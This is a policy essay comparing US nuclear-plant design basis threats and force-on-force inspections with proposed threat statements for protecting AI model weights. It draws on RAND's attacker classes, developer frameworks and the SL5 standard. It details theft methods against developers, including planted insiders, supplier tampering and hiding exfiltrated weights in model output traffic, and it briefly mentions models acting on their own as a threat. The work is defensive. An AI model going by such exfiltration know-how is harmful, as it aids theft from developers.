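The public text also omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs. The NRC puts these in "adversary characteristics documents", which are classified or contain Safeguards Information. An attacker who knew these details could bring more people or a heavier bomb than the plant had prepared for.

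Legally, the short public text is the requirement, and the secret documents are guidance on meeting it. The NRC can therefore change the numbers without writing a new rule, as long as the new numbers stay within the public text. The 2007 rule made such changes easier by removing a ceiling on weapons. The old text described weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatics, and the NRC shortened the phrase to "including".

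### From intelligence to a vote

The IAEA's method starts with a national threat assessment, in which a government works out which adversaries exist and what they can do. Officials then turn the assessment into a design basis threat for the sites that need one. The IAEA's guide gives separate roles to the state, its regulators and the operators. The NRC follows a similar order, and GAO's account of the 2003 revision shows how much judgement the process requires.

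The NRC collects no intelligence itself, so its threat staff read reports from the intelligence agencies. They normally report to the five commissioners twice a year. When terrorists use a new weapon or tactic, the staff discard it if the design basis threat already includes it or if a foreign army would be more likely to use it. Otherwise, they ask who used it, how often, how easily others could buy it and whether the target had guards comparable to a nuclear plant's. Weapons common in civil wars count for less than a weapon that attackers have used in a stable country, because a group in the United States would find them harder to obtain and hide.

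To set the number of attackers, the staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks. They had to decide how to count 11 September 2001, when 19 hijackers took four aircraft. One official US report called it four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated it as one act by four teams. The staff doubted that several such teams would converge on one plant, and thought a larger group would be more likely to be caught while preparing. The figure they chose falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells. Officials at other agencies had no information that contradicted it, but stressed how little anyone knew about threats to nuclear plants.

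The commissioners make the final decision by majority vote. In April 2003 they accepted the staff's proposed number of attackers and vehicle bomb size, reduced the weight each attacker would carry, and removed two weapons. The staff had found one weapon in caches inside the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner thought the weapons belonged to an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably defend against them.

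### Who is responsible for a stronger attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat at the largest adversary against which it believes private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend". Operators must be ready for that adversary. Stronger adversaries are chiefly the government's responsibility, and operators do not have to plan for them.

The law limits the weapons and tactics of private guards. A reactor's guards have to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission clarified in 2003 that the guards need not "defeat" the attackers, since that could require offensive tactics that only police or soldiers may use.

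Several commenters asked the NRC to say where an operator's responsibility ends. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted guards, police and federal agencies to plan together. It expected guards to keep resisting a force stronger than the design basis threat, though with less and less effect. The NRC also has no power to send troops to a plant. Inspectors can therefore check whether an operator is meeting its duty, but the government's response depends on what other agencies decide at the time.

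Some critics concluded that the government should take over plant security. The NRC argued that federal guards would answer to a different chain of command from the reactor's operators, which could make the plant less safe during an attack.

An older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), also limits what operators must do. Under it, an applicant for a reactor licence need not provide protection specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The government wrote the rule amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal appeals court upheld it in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), reasoning that no reactor design could withstand every modern weapon and that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack. The NRC's newer licensing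 rules also contain the exemption, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* section.

Read literally, "other person" could cover any terrorist group at war with the United States, which would leave little of the design basis threat. The nuclear industry cited the rule in 1994 to oppose adding vehicle bombs, and again in 2003 to oppose adding certain weapons. The NRC rejected the argument in 1994 because a vehicle barrier, unlike a missile defense, is practical to build. In 2007 it explained that the design basis threat "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality" of attackers. A plant must be ready for a small team with rifles even if a foreign government sends it, because the team's abilities fall within the threat. Defining the threat by attackers' abilities matters for model weights too, because the most capable potential thieves work for governments.

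### Aircraft and the Ninth Circuit

After September 2001, the most obvious omission from the design basis threat was an air attack. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, asked the NRC to make operators surround reactors with "beamhenges", steel beams joined by cables that would break up an aircraft before it hit. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider air attacks among twelve factors. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule supported beamhenges or something similar.

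The NRC left aircraft out of the design basis threat. It reasoned that shooting down an airliner takes military weapons, and that other agencies were responsible for airport screening, air patrols and closed airspace. Instead, a 2002 order required operators to plan how to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion. The NRC had studied a few plants in detail and reported that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect the public.

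The advocacy group Public Citizen, the Californian group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and New York State challenged the rule in court. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). All three judges accepted "reasonable expectation" as a way of dividing work between companies and the state, but they disagreed about applying it to aircraft.

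The two judges in the majority compared an airliner to a missile. Guards can fight people who drive a truck through a gate, but after a crash there is nobody left to fight. The majority also held that relying on other agencies is different from ignoring a risk. They did not rule on whether the plants would survive. They could overturn the agency's decision only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and they quoted an earlier judgment that had deferred to the NRC's conclusion "right or wrong". But they noted that the NRC no longer has the very broad freedom *Siegel* gave it to disregard enemy attacks, because it has since adopted design basis threats and Congress has told it what to consider.

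Judge Thomas, dissenting on this point, noted that the studies in the public record, some commissioned by the NRC, all found that certain plants might not withstand an airliner crash. One found that even a light aircraft hitting a control building could cause a meltdown. He thought the NRC could not rely on reassuring studies that contradicted every study the court could read.

The petitioners argued that passive defences against aircraft, such as steel shields, work without guards, just as the barriers that the NRC required in 1994 stop trucks without anyone firing. The court answered that the 1994 barriers went beyond what the law required, and that the NRC did not have to consider shields once it had excluded aircraft from the design basis threat. The NRC can therefore exclude an attack because guards could not fight it, even where a company might be able to limit the damage by building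 a passive defence. The NRC partly closed this gap in 2009, when it required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an airliner's impact.

### Whether the line follows cost

Critics suspected that the NRC used "reasonable" to mean affordable. This would be a serious legal problem because a 1987 appeals court ruling bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may consider cost for measures that go further. The NRC denied that it had defined the threat by cost, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the limits were due to practicality and the division of work with government.

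GAO's 2006 report contains the best evidence on the question. In January 2003 the NRC's threat staff sent a draft design basis threat to federal agencies, affected states and the nuclear industry. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to three items.

| Draft item | The association's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Attacks on that scale were improbable, and some sites lacked land for barriers far enough away | Staff cut the bomb to the size the association had proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
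| Certain weapons | One would make existing armoured posts obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year | Staff dropped some, and the commissioners dropped two more |
| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Staff kept it, but the commissioners let operators reduce its likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

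NRC officials told GAO that the staff made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence, citing, for example, how rarely terrorists had used bombs of the original size. GAO found that the process created the appearance of industry influence, because the same people were analysing the threat and hearing the industry's objections at the same time, but it did not find that lobbying had decided the outcome. The NRC had combined the two tasks to save time after the 2001 attacks. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* and called the industry's influence inappropriate.

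The commissioners discussed cost. They asked staff to study the cost of defending against one of the weapons they had removed, and one commissioner told GAO that he favoured including a weapon because he thought defending against it was affordable. The industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

The best defence of the NRC is that a design basis threat must take some account of what operators can do. If a site has no room to put a barrier at a safe distance, an order to withstand a bigger bomb does not change that. GAO accepted that the commissioners may consider what is reasonable. But one commissioner had a better proposal, to adopt the larger bomb for everyone and exempt sites without enough land. The exemptions would record which plants had weaker protection. Lowering the bomb size for every site hid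 that information and relaxed the standard for plants that had the space.

GAO recommended that the NRC keep its threat analysts apart from industry feedback, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding which threats private guards cannot reasonably be expected to face. The NRC made the first change. GAO later marked the second recommendation as implemented too, citing the 2007 rule. But in that rule the NRC had rejected detailed criteria as too restrictive, so people outside the agency cannot check its decisions against a written standard. The objection about cost is therefore only partly answered.

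The Energy Department and the NRC used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist cells, but the department's design basis threat for sites that terrorists might sabotage included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC had left out. Both agencies say that comparable facilities deserve comparable protection, so the difference suggests that an agency's design basis threat depends on more than intelligence.

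### Whether a written threat goes out of date

The NRC's first design basis threat, in 1977, described attackers with hand-held weapons and possible inside information. The agency added vehicle bombs in 1994, a year after an attack on the World Trade Center and an incident in which an intruder drove into a nuclear plant. It raised the number of attackers in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001. Both changes followed attacks that had shown the old description to be too weak. As of July 2026, the public text covered land and water vehicles but still did not mention drones.

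International guidance has had the same trouble. The IAEA's first guide to design basis threats, issued in 2009, relied partly on recommendations from 1999 that did not address cyber attacks. The 2021 guide covers computer security.

The NRC responds that its staff review the threat continually and can update the secret documents quickly. This works if someone acts on the reviews. When the commissioners approved the 2003 design basis threat, they said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust, which amounts to a decision to leave the description unchanged for a while.

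Frequent revisions make the threat harder for sites to meet, as the Energy Department found. It issued a new design basis threat for its nuclear weapons sites in May 2003 and told them to meet it by autumn 2006, but changed it in October 2004 and again in November 2005. New barriers and guard forces take years to plan and pay for, so a site could still be working towards one version when the next arrived. A regulator can reduce the problem by revising the numbers in the threat on a fixed schedule and using emergency orders for sudden changes, as the NRC did in 2002 and 2003.

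### Whether secrecy prevents criticism

The NRC first imposed the 2003 design basis threat by order, without asking for public comment. Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued, arguing that the agency had changed its rule unlawfully, and the NRC agreed to hold the public rulemaking that produced the 2007 text. Critics then complained that the numbers were still secret and that the agency could change them without the public knowing. The NRC had shown drafts of the secret documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute, New Jersey and Illinois because they had clearance and a need to know, but it had not shown them to citizen groups.

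The NRC replied that people could comment on how many attackers a plant should be prepared for without knowing the official figure, and many did. The Ninth Circuit held that the law allows the agency to rely on protected information. These answers show that the process was lawful, but commenters who argued for two dozen attackers could not learn whether the agency's figure was close to theirs.

Outsiders with security clearances provide a better safeguard. GAO's auditors compared the staff's recommendations with the commissioners' votes and published the discrepancies, but kept the numbers in a classified version of the report. The public learned that the commissioners had removed two weapons against the staff's advice, but not which weapons. Critics without clearance could challenge only what they could see, so the Ninth Circuit case was about aircraft rather than the number of attackers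 a plant must be able to stop.

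## Defining the attacker for model weights

No government has published a design basis threat for model weights. Developers and policy researchers mostly borrow a scale from RAND's 2024 study of weight security, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and six government specialists. The scale sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time, money and access they could put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which describes a system that should stop attackers of that class.

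### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, and strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
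| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The figures for an OC4 attacker are rough, because $10 million spread across a hundred people for a year is $100,000 each, which would hardly cover their pay. RAND explains that each additional operation costs a state far less than the full price because it reuses tools and access from earlier ones. An OC4 attacker also has resources that a criminal group cannot easily buy, such as legal protection at home and the power to intercept communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

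RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures differ. RAND's single scale cannot represent a weak outsider who has recruited a well-placed insider. The NRC avoids this problem by listing inside help as a separate attribute of the attacker.

The RAND study lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers' products, reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, and armed break-ins. For each method, the experts estimated how likely a single operation would be to get closer to the weights at an average technology company with only basic security. They gave a criminal group a 60 to 80 percent chance with bribery, but at most 20 percent with getting its own candidate hired. The estimate for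 the hiring method rises to between 40 and 60 percent for OC4 and above 80 percent for OC5. These figures are averages of the experts' opinions, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals.

The estimates are for one attempt. If a method works 20 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A developer targeted by several services therefore faces a higher risk of theft than the table shows.

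### The matching security levels

SL1 amounts to sensible use of commercial products, such as two-factor login and a cloud provider's data centres. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, logs every sensitive use of them and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

SL3 covers insiders. The developer reduces the number of people with access, lets those who remain reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and monitors employees for unusual behavior. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that one mistake does not expose the weights. SL4 moves the critical limits into hardware, including a cap on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. It also requires four independent layers of security and confidential computing, which protects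 the weights while the model is running.

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where the developer needs them to serve customers. Nobody enters the storage area without supervision, and the weights have eight layers of security and the same level of protection as Top Secret material. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

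RAND makes a weaker claim for its highest security level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of its operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The NRC asks for high assurance against the attacker it defines. The experts also disagreed about what the top levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND did not intend the levels as a standard. A regulator could adopt SL2 with little argument, but requiring SL4 or SL5 by law would mean taking sides in an unsettled dispute.

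Little independent evidence shows which level developers have reached. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which SL2 forbids. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. Neither estimate rests on a published audit, and companies may have improved since.

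### Changes since 2024

RAND returned to the scale in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which applies it to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. The report keeps the five attacker classes word for word, renames the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5, and adds five "insight security levels". It lists 44 methods of attack, six of them new, such as drawing a secret out of a researcher in conversation or reading it over someone's shoulder.

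An insight can fit into a few sentences, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so limiting data flow protects weights but does almost nothing for insights. Protecting an insight also requires protecting the weights, because they can reveal how the developer made them. Even so, a company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The distinction matters for any legal duty, because the knowledge needed to build a rival model can leak even if the weights stay secure.

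The attacker classes may be going out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that people with no expertise could now solve all of the hacking exercises it examined in under an hour, if they could install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its researchers expect unskilled users to be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already. One person with $1,000 is therefore more dangerous than in 2024, although the description of OC1 has not changed. A definition based on what the attacker can do, such as find an unknown flaw or stay hidden for six months, would stay accurate longer than one based on headcount.

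### What thieves have taken

The clearest court case concerns an employee. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre systems to a personal account while he was involved with technology companies in China. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Thiergart pointed out that the theft happened at a company many people regard as a leader in security.

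Ding took no model weights, so locking them down would not have stopped him. The same is true of a civil case from August 2025, in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI. These cases are evidence about insiders, but they involved secrets that engineers need to do their jobs.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time permanently leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developer had already shared a copy. A threat statement that covers only outsiders and the developer's own staff would miss leaks like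 these.

Outsiders have obtained information less valuable than weights from OpenAI and one of its suppliers. In early 2023 a hacker read messages on OpenAI's internal discussion forum, the *New York Times* reported the following year. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. Neither incident exposed weights, but the second shows that a developer can lose data through a supplier without any failure in its own systems.

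States clearly want AI technology. US agencies attribute distillation to Chinese firms, and RAND cites Operation Aurora, a campaign that stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies through targeted phishing. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a foreign state. This is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about. Such intruders also typically go unnoticed for years. Court records overrepresent insiders, because the police can arrest an engineer in California but not an intelligence officer abroad.

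### Whether existing statements would work as a design basis threat

A design basis threat has three useful properties. Someone other than the operator writes it, it is specific enough to test a site against, and an official can reject a plan that falls short. Several documents now describe the attackers that a developer's security should stop, but most lack at least two of these properties.

| Statement | Author | Attackers covered | Attackers left out |
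|---|---|---|---|
| Security Goal, EU Code of Practice | Each signatory | At least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, plus any others it expects | None by name |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard (May 2025) | Anthropic | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten comparable non-state groups, and insiders with lasting access to systems that handle weights |
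| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Google DeepMind | Those matching RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | At SL2, insiders and states |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI | No fixed class | No fixed class |
| SL5 standard (2026) | SL5 Task Force | The most capable states | None in its definition |

The Security Goal comes closest to a legal requirement, because the AI Office can question it. But under it a developer names types of attacker and gives no figures for their skill, staff or time. A developer could name "criminal groups and employees" without saying whether they would have a week or a year to steal the weights. The phrase about other expected attackers is useful because a company that has warned publicly about theft by foreign governments would find it hard to tell the Commission that it does not expect such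 theft.

Anthropic's standard is the most precise of the company documents, and an outside tester could use it to decide which attacks count. Its weakness is that Anthropic can change which attacks it covers. In the same month that the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4, it revised the text to exclude insiders with lasting access to weight systems. The revision may have been an honest account of what its defences could do. The NRC's commissioners also made their design basis threat easier to meet, but they did not have to meet it themselves.

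Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, so security for a model that might help build a weapon would not have to stop a disgruntled employee. The EU Code requires its signatories, including Google, to cover insiders, so Google needs a stronger security goal in Europe than its framework recommends for these models. OpenAI's framework describes types of control, such as layered defences and outside audits, but does not specify which attackers they must stop, so an inspector could check whether the controls exist but not whether they are enough.

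The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical side, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier developers, according to *About The Security Level 5 Task Force*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's top class of attacker, which consists of institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The online edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) contains 43 controls based on a US government catalogue of security measures. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare, and targets 2028 or 2029.

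This is the only statement in the table that comes from an outside body and starts from the strongest attacker. It is voluntary, and it describes the attacker without giving numbers. Among other unresolved issues, the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists whether encryption devices certified to an ordinary federal standard are good enough for the stated threat, or whether developers need the type that the National Security Agency approves for classified data.

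### A worked threat statement

Suppose a hypothetical developer sells access to a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. The developer has never published the weights, which fill one terabyte. A regulator could start from RAND's OC3 and OC4 and write the public statement in either of these ways.

| Attribute | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' skill | Ten professionals who can find an occasional unknown software flaw | A hundred specialists, including recruiters and burglars, with a stock of unknown flaws |
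| Insiders | One employee who takes a bribe or gives in to threats | The same, plus one person who took the job in order to steal |
| Time | Three months | One year |
| Access to suppliers | Can tamper with public software that the developer uses | Can also alter hardware before delivery |
| Goal | A complete copy, to sell or use for extortion | A complete copy, without the developer ever finding out |

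Like the NRC's text, both versions describe abilities and name no country, and the regulator could keep exact numbers in a confidential annex.

The insider line changes the developer's duties most. Requiring two people to approve any access to the raw weights is a good defence against one corrupt employee. In the state version there are two insiders, who might be the two approvers. The developer would then need a third approver from a different team, or hardware that will not release the whole file even if staff authorise it. It would also have to screen job applicants more carefully, because a monitoring system cannot detect a planted employee by a change in behaviour.

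A limit on data flow is less useful against a thief with more time. To take the whole terabyte, the criminal group, with 90 days, has to move about 129 kilobytes a second, while the state service, with a year, has to move only about 32. Suppose the model writes 100,000 tokens a second for all its customers, at roughly four bytes each, or 400 kilobytes a second of legitimate output. A cap at that level would let the whole file out in 29 days, so the cap alone cannot stop either thief, and the developer must also notice the theft. If the stolen data were hidden in ordinary output, it would take up about 32 percent of the traffic for the criminal group and only 8 percent for the state service, which is much easier to miss.

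RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective. The calculation suggests that the usefulness of a limit depends largely on how a developer uses the model. A cap on a research model that nobody outside the company can query could be thousands of times lower and would protect the model well.

If a supplier can alter hardware, it is unsafe to rely on any one product. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* therefore requires two encryption devices from different makers, in series, on links between buildings, so that an attacker would have to compromise both. It also sets a physical limit on data leaving the areas that hold weights, so that the limit still works if the software fails.

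The attacker's goal affects how a developer would learn of a theft. Criminal extortionists have to reveal themselves, so the developer might learn of the theft from the ransom note. A state spy wants to stay undetected, so the developer has only its own alarms and logs, and must assume that the thief will try to erase the logs. Adding sabotage to the attacker's goals would raise the security requirements further. The Task Force chooses its rules for buildings partly according to whether the threat is theft alone or also includes sabotage and models acting on their own.

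The first version corresponds roughly to SL3 and the second to SL4. RAND warns that SL4 means much larger sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and may require changes to how developers set up data centres. Developers might need years to meet the second version, even though a regulator could write it quickly.

### Who should defend against a foreign state

If model weights followed the nuclear division of duties between operator and government, the most likely serious thief, a foreign intelligence service, would fall within the duties of both. A developer could argue that such a service is an enemy of the state and therefore the government's responsibility, as the nuclear industry once argued about truck bombs.

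The first argument for putting the burden on companies is that the government has no force standing between a hacker and a developer's servers, so anything that stops the theft must already be in place, in systems that only the company controls. Most useful measures are also passive. Encryption and isolation work against a spy as well as a criminal, just as a vehicle barrier stops any driver.

State services also exploit common security weaknesses. RAND's experts gave an OC4 operation a better than 80 percent chance of making progress through unpatched software or exposed passwords at a company with basic security. A company that fixes these weaknesses forces the service to use rarer and more expensive methods. Because the company chose to build the model and earns money from it, it has a weak case for asking taxpayers to pay for routine precautions.

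The argument for making the state responsible is that it has resources and powers companies lack. An OC5 attacker may spend $1 billion on one operation, and few company boards would match that. Reaching SL5 could take an estimated five years of research and development, according to the forum post. Governments know which foreign services are active and what tools they use, and they can arrest agents, expel diplomats and threaten retaliation. A private company that hacked back would usually be breaking the law. If theft by a rival power endangers the whole country, it is also arguably fair for the whole country to pay for protection, which is close to the reasoning in *Siegel*.

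State protection has its own drawbacks. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the industry and notes that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that standard background checks can take months or years and that, by one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that engineers ordered to live somewhere remote would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, replied that the strictest rules would affect only the small groups working directly with the weights. RAND adds that a developer's own government can be a threat in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

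Most specialists who want SL5 therefore favour a shared effort. Thiergart argues that a developer could reach SL4 without coordination between industry and government, but not SL5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Companies could then postpone the heaviest costs, but this would work only if they decided to switch before the weights were stolen.

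Who can protect a model also depends on how its developer wants to use it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody can connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that operators could build now with proven technology if they accepted fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry. The report recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. A government could reasonably pay for such a site for its own work, but public money would be much harder to justify for protecting a chatbot with millions of customers, which the company keeps connected because that is how it earns its revenue.

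If the developer and the government share the burden, the boundary between their duties could be as unclear as it is under the NRC. A regulator of weights could avoid this by assigning each line of the threat statement to one or the other. In the worked example, the developer would be responsible for approvals, data limits and independent layers of defence. The government would help screen applicants for sensitive jobs, check hardware for tampering and warn the developer when a foreign intelligence service took an interest. If the government failed to do its part, the developer would still have to do its own.

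## Inspections and mock attacks

Once a regulator has described the attacker, its inspectors can ask whether a site's plan is good enough to stop that attacker, whether the staff carry it out, and whether the defence would work if someone attacked. A site can do well on one question and badly on another, so each needs its own kind of check.

| Question | Check that answers it | What the check can miss |
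|---|---|---|
| Is the plan adequate? | Reading the plan against the rules and the stated threat | Staff who ignore the plan |
| Do staff carry it out? | Site visits, records, interviews, tests of single alarms or locks | Parts that work alone but fail together |
| Does the defence work? | A mock attack on the whole system | Attacks that the testers did not try |

NRC staff review a plant's security plan before the agency grants a licence, inspectors check areas such as access control and guard training, and the agency tests the whole defence with mock attacks. In 2026, NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that these exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in plans and other documents. For example, after watching some exercises, staff advised plants on how guards could avoid shooting one another.

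### How a force-on-force inspection works

The NRC calls its mock attacks force-on-force exercises. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the agency tested each reactor site about once every eight years before September 2001, and now does so every three years. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring tests at least that often. The detailed procedure is secret, but the NRC has published an outline. In 2025 an inspection took two weeks on site and normally included two exercises.

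In the first week, inspectors tour the site, study how the guards plan to respond, and play out attacks on a model of the plant. Serving members of the US Special Operations Command then help the inspectors write scenarios aimed at the weak points they found. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed mission, which the inspectors approve.

The attackers then rehearse for two weeks (three from 2027) while the operator prepares the simulations. The operator can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat, so some of its staff know the plan of attack in advance and have to keep it from the guards.

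Each exercise requires two sets of guards, because one must keep protecting the site. Participants fire blanks, and laser equipment registers the hits. Controllers follow the participants and enforce the rules. At a reactor, the attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. At fuel plants with Category I material, the NRC also tests the defence against theft.

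The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the 2025 results for 17 reactor sites and one Category I plant.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed all of it | 2 |
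| Indeterminate | Something went too badly wrong with the exercise to judge it | 0 |

When inspectors find a deficiency, they stay on site until the operator has put temporary protection in place (NRC, 2013). The NRC then reviews the operator's longer-term repairs.

Until 2026, an ineffective exercise also led to a formal finding, which the NRC graded by colour from green (very low significance) to red. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 received a green finding, even when mock attackers had destroyed a whole target set. A green finding calls for no further action once the operator has corrected the problem.

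Fixing the weaknesses that an inspection finds can be expensive. GAO watched an inspection in which mock attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. Faulty laser equipment and poorly trained controllers left it unclear whether guards had already shot the attackers. The NRC required extra equipment at once and ordered a second inspection. The operator said that it spent $37 million over the next six months raising guard posts, demolishing buildings that could hide attackers and adding cameras. The site then passed the second inspection.

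### How much a good result proves

Plants used to do much worse. According to Lyman, by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested failed to stop the mock attackers. The plants had strengthened their security in advance, and the attackers were not always specialists. Lyman recalls that the NRC supplied the attackers, but the agency's inspector general found that the industry did, often using guards from the plant itself or from other plants.

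There have been zero to two ineffective exercises a year since 2018. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. That is close to the 2025 result, but the NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024. Lyman agrees that security has improved a great deal since the 1990s.

One good result is weak evidence that a particular plant is well defended. A plant that would lose three in ten attacks of the kind the NRC stages would still win a single exercise 70 percent of the time and, if the results were independent, two in a row 49 percent of the time. NRC staff made the related argument that each inspection should include two exercises because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

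GAO also noticed that an exercise ends when the guards stop the attackers. If that happens at the fence, inspectors don't see whether the defences inside would have worked. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, suggested letting the attackers go on to test each layer, and NRC officials thought the idea worth considering.

### Advance notice and hired attackers

When GAO studied the programme in 2006, plants learned the date of an inspection 8 to 12 weeks ahead. Brian objected that this gave guards ample time to prepare. GAO also found that mock attacks usually began soon after the start of the period agreed for them. At one site, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have revealed the targets. At another, guards could see attackers taking position inside the protected area.

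The NRC replied that it gives notice for safety and so that plants can arrange two sets of guards. It also told GAO that the mock attackers sometimes wait longer before starting, and that it had revised the safety walks. Safety and staffing are good reasons to tell a plant which week to expect an exercise, but neither explains why guards should be able to guess the hour.

The choice of mock attackers caused a bigger dispute. When the NRC redesigned the programme after 2001, it asked the industry to provide a trained team, and the Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) pointed out that Wackenhut already guarded 30 of the country's 64 nuclear plants, and called this a "blatant conflict of interest".

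The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found that Wackenhut and the institute had taken reasonable steps to separate the attackers from the guards, and that the NRC's inspectors seemed able to detect a rigged exercise. But nobody could guarantee that the two parts of the company never shared information, and the NRC could not enforce the separation because the company had promised it voluntarily.

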